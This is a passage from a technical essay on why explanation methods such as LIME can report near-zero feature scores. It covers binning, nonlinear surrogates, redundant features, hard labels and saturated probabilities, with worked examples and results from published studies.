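A surrogate can also score a feature near zero when the model has no interactions. For example, suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the model outputs x²/100, a U-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1. The input being explained has a value of 6, where the curve has a slope of 0.12.

With two bins, split at zero, the average output is 0.333 both in each bin and overall, so the score is zero. With four bins, the averages are 0.583, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.583. The input is in the last bin, so its score is 4/3 × (0.583 − 0.333) = 0.333.

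| Treatment of the column | Score at x = 6 |
|---|---|
| Two bins | 0 |
| Four bins | 0.333 |
| No bins, copies from the whole column | 0 |
| No bins, copies within 2 units of the input | 0.12 per unit |

In the third row, a straight line fitted to the whole U is flat, because the left half falls as much as the right half rises. In the last row, the line follows the curve closely, with an R² of 0.99.

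LIME's default four bins capture a U-shaped relationship but not a W-shaped one. For example, the output (|x| − 5)²/25 falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1 twice as x goes from −10 to 10. Its average is one third in each of the four bins, so the score is zero whatever the value of x.

A narrower kernel doesn't help here. For any model that is a sum of separate curves, one per column, Garreau and von Luxburg's general result simplifies to

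wⱼ = (average of column j's curve in its own bin) − (average of its averages in the other bins)

The kernel width drops out, as it did for linear models. Only thinner bins, or none, can show the slope at 6.

### A slope that reverses near the input

Without bins, the sampling radius determines whether a bend in the curve affects the score. For example, f(x) = |x| has a slope of −1 below zero and +1 above it. If the input is 0.1 and copies are drawn evenly from within a radius r of it, the fitted slope is (3t − t³)/2 when r is at least 0.1, where t = 0.1/r. The slope is 1 at a radius of 0.1, 0.69 at 0.2, 0.15 at 1 and 0.03 at 5. At a radius of 5, the feature looks irrelevant even though the function's slope at the input is 1.

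Most proposals try to avoid this averaging, but LINEX deliberately gives such features a score of zero. Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, who presented it in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (NeurIPS 2023), had in mind people who act on explanations. If one loan applicant learns that a higher salary would get the loan approved, and a nearly identical applicant learns the opposite, neither can use the answer. They therefore preferred a score of zero to one whose sign depends on small details of the sample.

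LINEX draws one set of altered copies and resamples it, with repeats allowed, to make two or more "environments". Each environment has its own linear model, and the explanation is the sum of these models. LINEX fits the models in turn, adjusting each one's coefficients so that the sum fits that environment's copies as well as possible while no coefficient exceeds a limit γ in size.

Suppose the limit is 1 and the environments' own best slopes for a feature are 0.5 and −0.3. One environment's model raises the sum and the other's lowers it until their coefficients reach +1 and −1, so the sum is zero. If the best slopes are 0.5 and 0.3, the coefficients end at +1 and −0.7, and the sum is 0.3. Dhurandhar and colleagues proved that, for two environments, the score is zero if the slopes have different signs and otherwise equals the slope closer to zero. Their proof assumes independent features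 and a loose limit on the total size of the coefficients. With an odd number of environments, the score is the median slope, according to the supplement to *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), the preprint of the same paper.

In tests on two tabular datasets, two image collections and one set of film reviews, LINEX did better than the competing method in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in 5. On the Iris flower data, the average difference between the coefficients of neighbouring flowers was 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX, while the surrogate's error barely changed (0.015 and 0.013). On pictures of clothing, with realistic altered copies, LINEX had an error of 0.100, compared with 0.001 for a competing linear method. LINEX needs no more model outputs than LIME but takes about 2.5 times as long.

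They also applied LINEX to a financial institution's fraud detector, which was about 91% accurate. Experts found that LINEX's scores, especially their signs, made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. A low country index means high risk, so that feature's score should be negative. LINEX mostly gave it a negative score, whereas LIME gave it a positive one for many invoices.

A LINEX zero doesn't prove that the model's slope reverses nearby. The environments are resamples of the same copies, so with enough copies they all have nearly the same slope, and LINEX gives about the same result as the ordinary fit. In the |x| example at a radius of 0.2, both environments would have a slope near 0.69 despite the reversal. The slopes are likely to differ in sign only when the pooled slope is small compared with the sampling noise, which can also happen when a feature has a weak but steady effect. Someone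 trying to explain an all-zero result should therefore expect more zeros from LINEX than from LIME.

### Replacing the line

Replacing the straight line with a more flexible surrogate solves the problem for some models but not others. A quadratic surrogate adds a term for each product of two features. For the "both equal" rule, the formula 1 − z′₁ − z′₂ + 2z′₁z′₂ matches the model on all four combinations, so R² rises from 0 to 1. But a quadratic surrogate cannot fit a parity rule over three features, because when each feature is set by a fair coin flip, the output has no correlation with any single feature or any product of two.

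A decision tree can also serve as a nonlinear surrogate. *bLIMEy* (2019) fitted a small tree to a random forest's outputs on a dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents. The tree followed the curved boundary near the chosen point better than a linear surrogate did, and its splits gave if-then conditions instead of weights.

An ordinary decision tree's output changes in abrupt steps. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) presents a method, NDT-LIME, that smooths them. NDT-LIME fits a decision tree to the weighted copies and rewrites it as a small neural network, with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. It then replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual one and adjusts the whole network to match the model's outputs more closely.

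They explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight standard tabular datasets. The R² column in the table below comes from the same paper and is for GLIME, Tan and colleagues' method from the previous section, which keeps the straight line but draws its copies near the input.

| Dataset | LIME, straight line | GLIME, straight line | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
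| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree fits better than LIME's straight line on seven of the eight tables. California Housing is the best evidence that the straight line limits the fit, since better sampling raises R² only to 0.465 while a nonlinear surrogate reaches 0.960. On the other tables, sampling accounts for much of the gap. Averaged over all eight, R² is 0.51 for LIME, 0.66 for GLIME and 0.75 for the neural tree, and GLIME's straight line has the best fit of all on Breast Cancer and Ames Housing. The comparison may favor GLIME somewhat if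 its scores come from copies closer to the input.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also varied the depth of the network. They report that the straight line's R² often fell below 0.2 once the network had three or more hidden layers, and they conclude that linear models are fundamentally unable to approximate such networks. That conclusion is too strong, because in their main results for a network with four hidden layers, LIME's line never scores below 0.24 and twice exceeds 0.86.

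Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, changed both the sampling and the surrogate. Their method, HF-LIME, draws copies from a ball around the input and fits a sum of hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a chosen point and rise in a straight line on the other. They tested it on five tabular datasets (Wine, Diabetes, Breast Cancer, Credit and Liver) with three kinds of model and six kernel widths, and measured the typical error over 50,000 new copies.

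HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. LEMON, an older method that uses the same ball but keeps the straight line, already had an error 47% lower than LIME's. Replacing the line removed about a third of the remaining error.

Random forests benefited most. On the Wine data at a width of 0.3, the error was 0.118 with LIME, 0.051 with LEMON and 0.017 with HF-LIME. But for neural networks at LIME's default width, HF-LIME's average error over the five tables was only about 5% lower than LEMON's. On Breast Cancer it was higher (0.287 against 0.228), so Shrestha and colleagues' statement that HF-LIME consistently had the lowest error isn't quite right.

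### A poor fit is not a near-zero explanation

These experiments measure how well the surrogate fits, which is a different matter from whether its scores vanish. If the features vary independently in the copies and there is no penalty, then

R² × (variance of the output) = Σ wⱼ² × (variance of feature j)

A surrogate with a moderate R² therefore can't score every feature near zero unless the output hardly varies. On California Housing, which has eight columns, LIME's R² was 0.297. A change of one standard deviation in at least one column must then move the surrogate's prediction by at least √(0.297/8) ≈ 0.19 standard deviations of the output. If every column's effect were below 0.01 standard deviations, R² would be less than 0.0008.

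When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated LIME on California Housing with new random copies, the lists of scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means identical proportions. If the scores were only noise around zero, their proportions would have changed each time. The straight line left out 70% of the variation in this model, but it still picked up a clear and repeatable trend.

### Scores for features that the model is not using

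Amoukou and Brunel's experiment shows that nonlinearity can cause the opposite error. Their simplest model takes six columns with values between −1 and 1. It outputs X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is zero or less and X₃ + X₄ when X₆ is positive, so only two of the first four columns contribute to the sum for any given input.

They left X₆ out of the ranking and checked how often each of the two contributing columns had one of the two largest scores. Over 50 runs, LIME with default settings identified 53% of the contributing columns and Shapley values identified 41%. Picking two of the remaining five columns at random would identify 40% on average. With two more complicated models, LIME identified 43% and 44%.

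The wide-radius formula explains why LIME does so badly. Take an input with X₁ = X₂ = 0.8, X₃ = X₄ = −0.8 and X₆ = −0.3, for which the output is 1.6. At the default width, X₆ stays on its own side of zero in about 52% of the weighted copies, and in the rest the model uses the other pair. The scores are:

| Column | Used for this input? | LIME score |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | yes, added together | 0.52 each |
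| X₃ and X₄ | no | −0.48 each |
| X₆ | yes, selects the pair | 0.08 |

The unused columns score almost as high as the used ones. Among the columns that matter, only X₆ scores low, although moving it across zero would change the output from 1.6 to −1.6. Amoukou and Brunel excluded X₆ because a column that separates the two regions might also count as important for the model overall. That is reasonable for their purpose, but their percentages therefore exclude the one near-zero error in this model.

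Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, identified 97% of the contributing columns, but this share fell to 67% for the model built from products of columns. R-LOCO trains one predictor on all the columns and others with one column left out, and it records how much each omission worsens the prediction for each row. It then groups rows with similar losses and gives every row its group's average. They also show that the grouping fails for the X₂-or-−X₂ model described earlier, because both halves of the data have the same losses.

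### When nonlinearity does produce zeros

When each copy either keeps or loses a feature, that feature's surrogate coefficient averages its effects over many combinations of the other features. The coefficient is therefore positive if adding the feature sometimes raises the output and never lowers it. This is why the AND rule's scores stay at 0.5, even though the rule is as nonlinear as "both equal". Under any rule in which features only add evidence, the scores can become small, as with the eight-patch detector, but there are no negative effects to cancel the positive ones.

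A feature that affects the output scores exactly zero only if it raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others, by equal amounts on average. For every score to be near zero, this must hold at least approximately for all features. Negation can produce such reversals, since "not" reverses the effect of the word after it. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0.8 for "not bad", 0.1 for "bad", 0.3 for "not" and 0.5 for an empty text. The word "bad" lowers the output by 0.4 on its own and raises it by 0.5 after "not", so its score at q = 1/2 is only 0.05. But "not" still scores 0.25, because it lowers the output by 0.2 on its own and raises it by 0.7 before "bad". Ordinary interactions are seldom as evenly balanced as parity, so they are more likely to give one feature a near-zero score than to do so for all of them.

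A linear surrogate fails to match a nonlinear model only when the radius is also wide. If the radius is small enough that only the original input and the d copies with one feature removed count, the surrogate can match all d + 1 outputs exactly, whatever the model, because it has d + 1 adjustable numbers.

Smooth models of unbinned numbers behave similarly. LEMON's straight line had an error of 0.273 at the default width and 0.007 at a width of 0.1 in Shrestha and colleagues' results for a neural network on the Wine data. Part of that drop is automatic, because the network's output varies less over a smaller ball, so even a constant would have a smaller error there. R² would distinguish a better fit from this reduced variation, but they report only the error.

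### What a richer surrogate costs

A surrogate with more terms needs more perturbed copies of the input. For an image with 20 patches, a quadratic surrogate has 211 coefficients, and LIME's default of 1,000 copies for images is enough to fit them. For a review with 200 distinct words, it has 20,101 coefficients, about four times LIME's default of 5,000 copies for text. The regression then has no unique solution without a penalty, and much of the result would depend on that penalty.

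More flexible surrogates can also vary more between runs. On the Digits data, the similarity between repeated explanations was 0.980 with LIME's linear surrogate and 0.816 with the neural tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation could raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but that would help only if the user could recognise which one it was.

Readability is harder to measure. A linear surrogate scores each feature by its coefficient, but a curved surrogate has a different slope at each point, so someone has to choose how to turn it into one score per feature. Depending on that choice, the scores can again be zero. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define the neural tree's explanation as its slope at the input, which is zero at the bottom of a U even if the tree fits the whole curve perfectly.

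HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature. A straight line through a point t consists of two hinges, one rising to the right with coefficient 1 and one rising to the left with coefficient −1. If the method adds these coefficients, a feature with a linear effect gets a score of zero.

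## The view that features stand in for one another

When a model's features only add evidence, their effects don't cancel, but their scores can still be close to zero if the features can replace one another. Suppose a film review contains ten different words of praise, and a classifier calls a review favourable if it contains at least one such word. Deleting any one of the ten changes nothing because nine remain, but deleting all ten reverses the classification. A score of zero for each word would be correct as the effect of removing that word alone, but it would not mean that the classifier ignores praise.

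### A cancer classifier with no important measurement

The documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn includes an example, *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, that trains a random forest of 100 decision trees to tell malignant breast tumours from benign ones. The dataset has 30 measurements for each of 569 tumours, including the radius, perimeter and area of the cell nuclei. The forest classifies about 97% of the held-out tumours correctly.

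The example calculates each measurement's permutation importance by shuffling its column, so that each tumour gets another tumour's value, and recording how far the accuracy falls. On the training data, shuffling any one column lowers accuracy by at most 0.012, or about five tumours out of 426. On the 143 held-out tumours the changes look like chance, which isn't surprising because a single tumour changes the accuracy by 0.007.

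Some of the measurements must matter, because the forest is right 97% of the time. The scores are low because radius, perimeter and area carry nearly the same information, and the forest uses all of them. Each split in a tree is chosen from only about five random columns (√30), so some trees use the radius where others use the perimeter or the area. Shuffling the radius causes errors in the trees that depend on it, but the other trees outvote them. According to scikit-learn, not every kind of model behaves this way.

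The remedy in the example is to keep one measurement from each group of similar ones. The distance between two columns is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is their rank correlation, which is 1 if they always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. A clustering procedure called Ward's method merges the closest columns step by step into a tree, which the user cuts into clusters at a chosen height (1 in the example). A new forest, trained on one column from each cluster, again classifies 97% of the held-out tumours correctly. The new permutation scores are described in the example as meaningful but shown only in a plot. They should be more informative than the old ones, since most of the near-duplicates are gone.

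However, the new scores describe only the new forest. To explain the original forest's decisions, one can keep that forest and shuffle a whole cluster of features at once. Sadeghi and Karami (2026) did this in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, for a model that classifies objects in the sky as galaxies, quasars or stars. Three of its features describe an object's apparent size and are almost duplicates. They scored 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005 when shuffled separately, but 0.0021 when shuffled together, three times the sum of their separate scores.

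Even 0.0021 is small, because the model could also use redshift, a feature outside the cluster, as a substitute. Redshift, the stretching of an object's light, separates the classes so well that it made up 80% of the total importance. In a model without redshift, the joint score of the three size features was 0.1422. Yet adding rescaled versions of the size measurement to the raw data did not improve classification. Sadeghi and Karami therefore read 0.1422 as the model's reliance on size, not as the contribution of the extra columns.

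*Learning the mechanisms of network growth* (2024) describes the same problem in a classifier of growing networks. The permutation scores of its top features added up to much less than 1, and the paper calls them uninformative for that reason.

All of these scores describe a whole dataset and don't carry over directly to a single prediction. Permutation importance based on accuracy detects only changes in the predicted class. If a different radius lowered one tumour's predicted probability of being malignant from 0.99 to 0.70, the accuracy would stay the same, but the local effect would be 0.29. LIME's default settings for tables also change most columns at once, so a feature's substitutes are often changed along with it. LIME could easily give clearly nonzero scores for a forest whose permutation scores are all near zero.

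### What the local scores are

Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of k features is present and 0 otherwise, and the input contains all k. The OR rule in the first section is the case k = 2.

For k of 2 or more, removing one feature leaves at least one other, so the single-removal effect is 0.

For the surrogate coefficient, copies that keep feature i always have an output of 1. Copies without it have an output of 0 only if the other k − 1 features are missing too, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(k−1), where q is again the keep probability. The difference between the two average outputs is

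wᵢ = 1 − [1 − (1 − q)^(k−1)] = (1 − q)^(k−1)

A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the features are added in random order. Only the first of the k to be added changes the output, and each is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k.

| Substitutes k | Single-removal effect | Coefficient, q = 0.27 | Coefficient, q = 0.5 | Coefficient, q = 0.9 | Shapley value |
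|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 |

With ten substitutes and q = 0.5, the three measures are 0, about 0.002 and 0.1. The ten Shapley values add up to 1, the full difference between having all the features and having none. The ten coefficients add up to only 0.02.

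Narrowing the sampling radius pushes the coefficients of interchangeable features even closer to zero, because it raises q, which leaves even fewer copies without any of the substitutes. At q = 0.9, the coefficient for k = 10 is a billionth. Narrowing the radius has the opposite effect when every feature is necessary, as with the eight-patch detector.

The sample may contain no evidence of the group. At q = 0.5, a copy loses all ten features with probability 1/1,024. A run of 1,000 copies has a 38% chance of containing no such copy, in which case every recorded output is 1 and every coefficient is exactly zero. Even with unlimited copies, the surrogate's R² is only about 0.01.

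### How many substitutes it takes

Under LIME's default settings, two or three substitutes are too few to produce a near-zero explanation. Pushing each coefficient below 0.01 takes about eight interchangeable patches for an image, where q is close to 0.5, and about 17 interchangeable columns for a table, where q is a little over 0.25.

Text lies in between. Copies that have lost nearly every word are fairly common, but the kernel gives them little weight. For a long text, these two effects together give each of ten interchangeable words a coefficient of about 0.007, and nine such words are enough to bring each coefficient below 0.01. The words have to be different, because removing "superb" from a review that uses it ten times removes all ten at once.

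The rest of the input must also be unimportant, or some other feature would get a clear score. Redundancy is therefore a plausible cause of near-zero explanations for long reviews and for pictures with large uniform subjects, but a much less plausible one for a table of ten columns.

Clustering can help here too. If LIME treats the ten words of praise as one feature, which it keeps or deletes as a unit, that feature's coefficient is 1. But the cluster has to include all ten words. If it leaves one out, that word can stand in for the other nine, and at q = 0.5 the cluster and the omitted word each have a coefficient of 0.5. If it leaves out five, the cluster and each of the five omitted words have a coefficient of 0.03.

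### Correlated columns and interchangeable cues

"Redundancy" can refer to the data or to the model. Two columns of data are redundant if each can be predicted from the other. Cues are redundant in a model if any one of them is sufficient for its prediction. A model can easily learn interchangeable cues from correlated data, but it does not always do so.

For example, a hospital might record fever in two columns, one filled in by a nurse and one by a doctor, that always agree. The input is a patient with a fever, so both columns are 1. Four models could use these columns as follows:

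| Model's rule | Single-removal effects (nurse, doctor) | Surrogate coefficients (nurse, doctor) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's column only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Either column is enough | 0, 0 | 1 − q, 1 − q |
| Both columns are necessary | 1, 1 | q, q |

The four models have the same output for every real patient, and so the same accuracy. Their outputs differ only when the two columns have different values, which happens only in an explainer's altered copies. If the explainer replaced a removed value with a likely one given the other column, it would put the 1 back, and removing either value alone would have no effect. Although the columns are perfectly correlated, only one of the four models treats them as interchangeable, and the first doesn't use the doctor's column at all.

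The training method influences which rule a model learns. A linear model with a ridge penalty will split the weight equally between the two columns, because the squares of two weights of 0.5 add up to only half the square of a single weight of 1. An L1 penalty depends on absolute size, so splitting the weight doesn't reduce it, and the model will often drop a column that is slightly noisier. A correlation matrix doesn't show which of these happened, so the clusters in the scikit-learn example are only candidates for interchangeable features and have to be tested on the model itself.

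Correlated columns can also behave in the opposite way to substitutes, with each mattering more alone than the pair does together. Suppose a model uses a patient's weight today minus their weight yesterday. The two columns are almost identical, yet replacing either one with another patient's value would change the output greatly, while removing both would lose only the small difference between them. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) simulated two features with conflicting signals. As their correlation approached 1, the pair's importance as a group fell to zero.

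Cues can also be interchangeable without being correlated. A spam filter might block any message that mentions a lottery prize and any message with a suspicious attachment, even if the two rarely occur together in its training data. For the rare message that has both, removing either cue alone has no effect, and clustering the columns by correlation would not group them together.

The same distinction matters when choosing how to score a group. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) suggests that when groups are correlated, retraining the model without a group may be preferable to shuffling the group's values. Retraining is a good way to decide which data to collect, but it can make a group look dispensable when the original model depends on it completely, because the retrained model can learn to use substitutes that the original ignored.

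Some explanation methods are designed to give duplicates a score of zero. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each part of a language model's prompt by the information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. They want to avoid giving repeated instructions extra credit, and they prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. This is stricter than their opening example, in which one person gives directions to a café, a second repeats them, and the explanation is supposed to credit mainly the first. They also state that adding a redundant part to a prompt leaves the scores of the existing parts unchanged, but that can't be true of an exact copy, because adding it reduces the original's score to zero.

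### How redundant photographs are

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every picture in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, with the average colour, and trained a standard image network from scratch on the damaged pictures. The network classified 63.53% of the damaged test pictures correctly, compared with 76.68% for a network trained and tested on intact ones, so a random tenth of the pixels evidently carries most of the information.

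Hooker and colleagues also gave the damaged pictures to a network that had trained on intact ones, and its accuracy was 0.5%. So the pictures were highly redundant, but this network could not use the redundancy. LIME doesn't retrain the model, so the 63.53% is not evidence that the model's own features are interchangeable. The 0.5% isn't good evidence that they aren't, because, as Hooker and colleagues point out, the network hadn't trained on pictures with scattered blank pixels, and the damage itself may have caused the errors. LIME blanks out whole patches and leaves the others intact, which is probably less disruptive.

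The experiment was part of the ROAR ("remove and retrain") benchmark. ROAR removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, retrains the network, and treats a larger loss of accuracy as a sign of a better ranking. In a small synthetic test, only 4 of 16 features were informative, and Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 first. The retrained model lost no accuracy until they began removing the informative features, while the original model's accuracy fell quickly. Redundant features are a weakness of ROAR, as they are of single removals. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if a set of features is fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until the last of them is gone.

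Later work gives reasons to be cautious about ROAR results that depend on a ranking. For three explanation methods tested on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found no loss of accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed. But *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, if a method tends to select a bird's outline, the bird's shape is still visible after those pixels are blanked out. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to how blurry the rankings are. The result for random removal avoids both problems because random positions contain no information about the picture.

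### Language models that read the same fact twice

Tests on language models address the question more directly, because they remove evidence from the input of a fixed model. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about long documents such as financial reports, where a figure in a chart often appears again in the text or the summary. A necessary fact also appeared outside its listed source passage for 19.5% of the questions in one benchmark and 28% in another. Human reviewers found copies for some of the questions labelled as having none, so the true rates are probably higher.

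They then gave four models six pages of a document with some regions covered. For questions that a model had answered correctly from the uncovered pages, they checked how often the answer was still correct:

| Model | Fact has copies: listed source covered | Fact has copies: all known places covered | Fact has no known copy: source covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
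| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

When the fact also appeared elsewhere, covering its listed source usually had no effect. Covering every known copy made most of the answers wrong, except with GPT-6.1 Sol. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, depending on the model, removing only the listed source would have made it look unnecessary, even though the answer depended on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers (4% to 10%), so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the result.

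The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correctly answered copy questions per model. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol also failed a check that Yuan and colleagues set in advance, because they answered too many questions correctly after the only known source was covered. In most of those cases, the fact was still legible in a picture or elsewhere in the pages, or the model could infer it. Missed copies shrink the measured effect of redundancy, so the failed check doesn't undermine the main finding.

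The experiment also included ContextCite, a local surrogate that fits a sparse linear model to a language model's outputs on altered versions of its input, each of which keeps each block of text with probability 0.5. When a fact had copies, the listed source scored 10.1 on average, compared with 32.8 for a source without copies. Together, all the places that stated the fact scored 30.6. At q = 0.5, the formula above predicts that each of two substitutes gets half the score of a sole source, and each of three gets a quarter. The measured share was 31%, between the two. Individual scores had a correlation of only 0.46 between runs with 64 and 128 altered versions, so only the averages mean much.

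ContextCite therefore divided the credit without losing it, as expected when sources have few substitutes. Removing one source at a time is much more likely to lose credit. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that this method measures a document's contribution only when all the others are present. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every agent in a team of language-model agents has an identical clone. Scores from removing one agent at a time collapse because the clone does the missing agent's work.

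Information a language model memorized in training may also substitute for its input, and no explainer can delete it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one in the passages given to a model, then asked the question again. If the model still gave the original date, it must have memorized that date in training. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, and the four larger models nearly always cited a passage for such claims anyway.

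Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify the remembered claims by removing one passage at a time and measuring how much less likely the answer became. This ranked a claim taken from the passages above a remembered one only 54% to 67% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The drop can be small for both kinds of claim, because another passage may supply the missing information, just as memory does. The two kinds differ only when all the passages are removed. An answer that came from the passages should then change, whereas a fully remembered answer stays the same whichever passages the explainer removes. For a fully remembered answer, every passage therefore correctly gets a single-removal effect, a surrogate coefficient and a Shapley value of zero.

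## The view that the report is correct because the output is flat

Scores near zero can also be correct for an ordinary classifier, as they are for a language model that answers from memory. This happens when the classifier's output for a particular input hardly changes, whichever features the explainer removes.

A flat output is enough to produce a near-zero explanation, even if nothing is wrong with the kernel, the surrogate or the sample. With many samples and independent removals, a surrogate coefficient is a difference between two average outputs. If every output lies between 0.990 and 0.995, that difference can't exceed 0.005, and the ridge penalty can only shrink it.

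### Hard labels

A hard label is the winning class without its probability. If deleting some words lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.60, the label stays the same, so an explainer that receives only labels records no change.

Lightrun's *LimeTextExplainer returns a lot zeros only explanations*, a copy of a 2020 GitHub issue, describes a likely case of this. A user ran LIME on about 800 texts with several kinds of model, including logistic regression and XGBoost, and always got 300 to 400 explanations that contained only zeros. This happened with both long texts and short ones, such as "This ball is red and gold". The user had given LIME the function `predict`, which in scikit-learn returns a class, instead of `predict_proba`, which returns probabilities.

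In October 2020 a LIME maintainer asked whether the prediction was the same for every shortened version of the sentence, listed a few to try, and suggested using `predict_proba` "to get a bit of signal". In December the maintainer added that the probabilities might not be changing much either, or that the explanation might be just the intercept. Switching to probabilities was therefore a sensible first step, but it wasn't guaranteed to fix the near-zero scores.

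If those zeros were exact, the 300 to 400 texts would all be in the class that the model assigns to an empty text, which would explain why their length made no difference. About a sixth of LIME's altered copies of a six-word text are empty, and the scores can be exactly zero only if those copies get the same label as the original. This wouldn't follow if the user had rounded the scores, because an empty copy has a weight of only 0.0003, too little for a different label to show after rounding.

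A second issue, Lightrun's *LIME explain instance resulting in empty graph*, involves a table with more than 3,000 columns. The user passed LIME the "prediction" column from Spark, a data-processing system, which contains hard labels when the model is a classifier. Every listed score was 0.0, and the user wondered whether LIME had rounded small scores to one decimal place. Apparently it had not, because the copy of LIME's tabular code on Hugging Face lists the coefficients unrounded. Under the default kernel, exact zeros mean that the model's output was almost certainly the same for all 5,000 altered rows. Either no row crossed a class boundary, or the model put everything in one class.

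The tabular code has two safeguards against hard labels, but hard labels can easily get past both. The code stops with an error if a classifier returns a plain list with one number per row. A reply in Lightrun's *Getting LIME does not currently support classifier models without scores for LinearSVC* recommends reshaping the list into a one-column table, which avoids the error. The code also prints a warning if the numbers in any row don't add up to 1. With one column of class numbers, a row in class 1 passes that check, so if every altered copy is in class 1, all the scores are zero and no warning appears. Labels written as (1, 0) and (0, 1) never trigger the warning because each pair adds up to 1.

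When the output is constant, LIME's R version instead stops with an error about the constant response and a request to check the model. *Questions tagged [lime]*, a copy of a Stack Overflow page, includes a question from a user whose random forest triggered this error. Stopping is safer than returning zeros that look like ordinary scores, although there may be nothing wrong with the model.

For models that return only labels, one LIME variant on GitHub enlarges the sampling radius step by step, up to a set maximum. If the model still gives every sampled copy of the input the same label, the variant returns zero for every feature. Otherwise, it fits a logistic regression to the labels. Its zeros therefore mean it found no other class within the maximum radius, which is more informative than finding none at a single arbitrary width.

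### Saturated probabilities

Probabilities can also be flat. Many classifiers add up evidence on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), and then convert the total to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

The slope of this curve is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99, and 0.0003 at p = 0.9997. Training usually keeps pushing the probability of the correct class closer to 1. An accurate model's outputs therefore often fall on the nearly flat part of the curve, which makes small feature scores more likely.

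Suppose a model has ten features, each of which adds 0.8 to the log-odds when present, and that the log-odds is zero without them.

| Features removed | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.99966 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.99925 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 0.99632 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.98201 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 0.91683 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.68997 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.50000 |

Removing one feature lowers the probability by only 0.0004, and removing five lowers it by less than 0.02. But the model adds up equal evidence from ten features, and removing all ten would lower the probability to 0.5.

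LIME's scores for this model depend on the keep probability q and on which output the user chooses to explain:

| Output | Single-removal effect | Coefficient, q = 0.27 | Coefficient, q = 0.5 | Coefficient, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0004 | 0.078 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Hard label | 0 | 0.059 | 0.002 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Log-odds | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The hard-label row is the same as the row for ten interchangeable features in the previous section. If a probability of exactly 0.5 counts as the other class, the label changes only when all ten features are missing, so any one feature is enough to preserve it. The features are not interchangeable on the log-odds scale, where each makes its own contribution, but they become interchangeable when the log-odds are converted to a label.

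Hard labels don't always give smaller scores than probabilities. If the same model starts from a log-odds of −4 instead of 0, the label changes when about half of the features are missing. At q = 0.5, each feature then scores 0.25 with hard labels and 0.15 with probabilities. Hard-label scores are zero when the altered copies all stay on one side of the boundary, and large when many cross it.

At a table's default width (q = 0.27), ten saturated features still get a clear score of 0.078 each, because most copies have lost enough features to leave the flat part of the curve. More evidence makes each score smaller. With 20 such features in an image, where q is close to 0.5, each scores only about 0.001. Saturation therefore explains near-zero scores better for a picture or text with a lot of evidence than for a small table.

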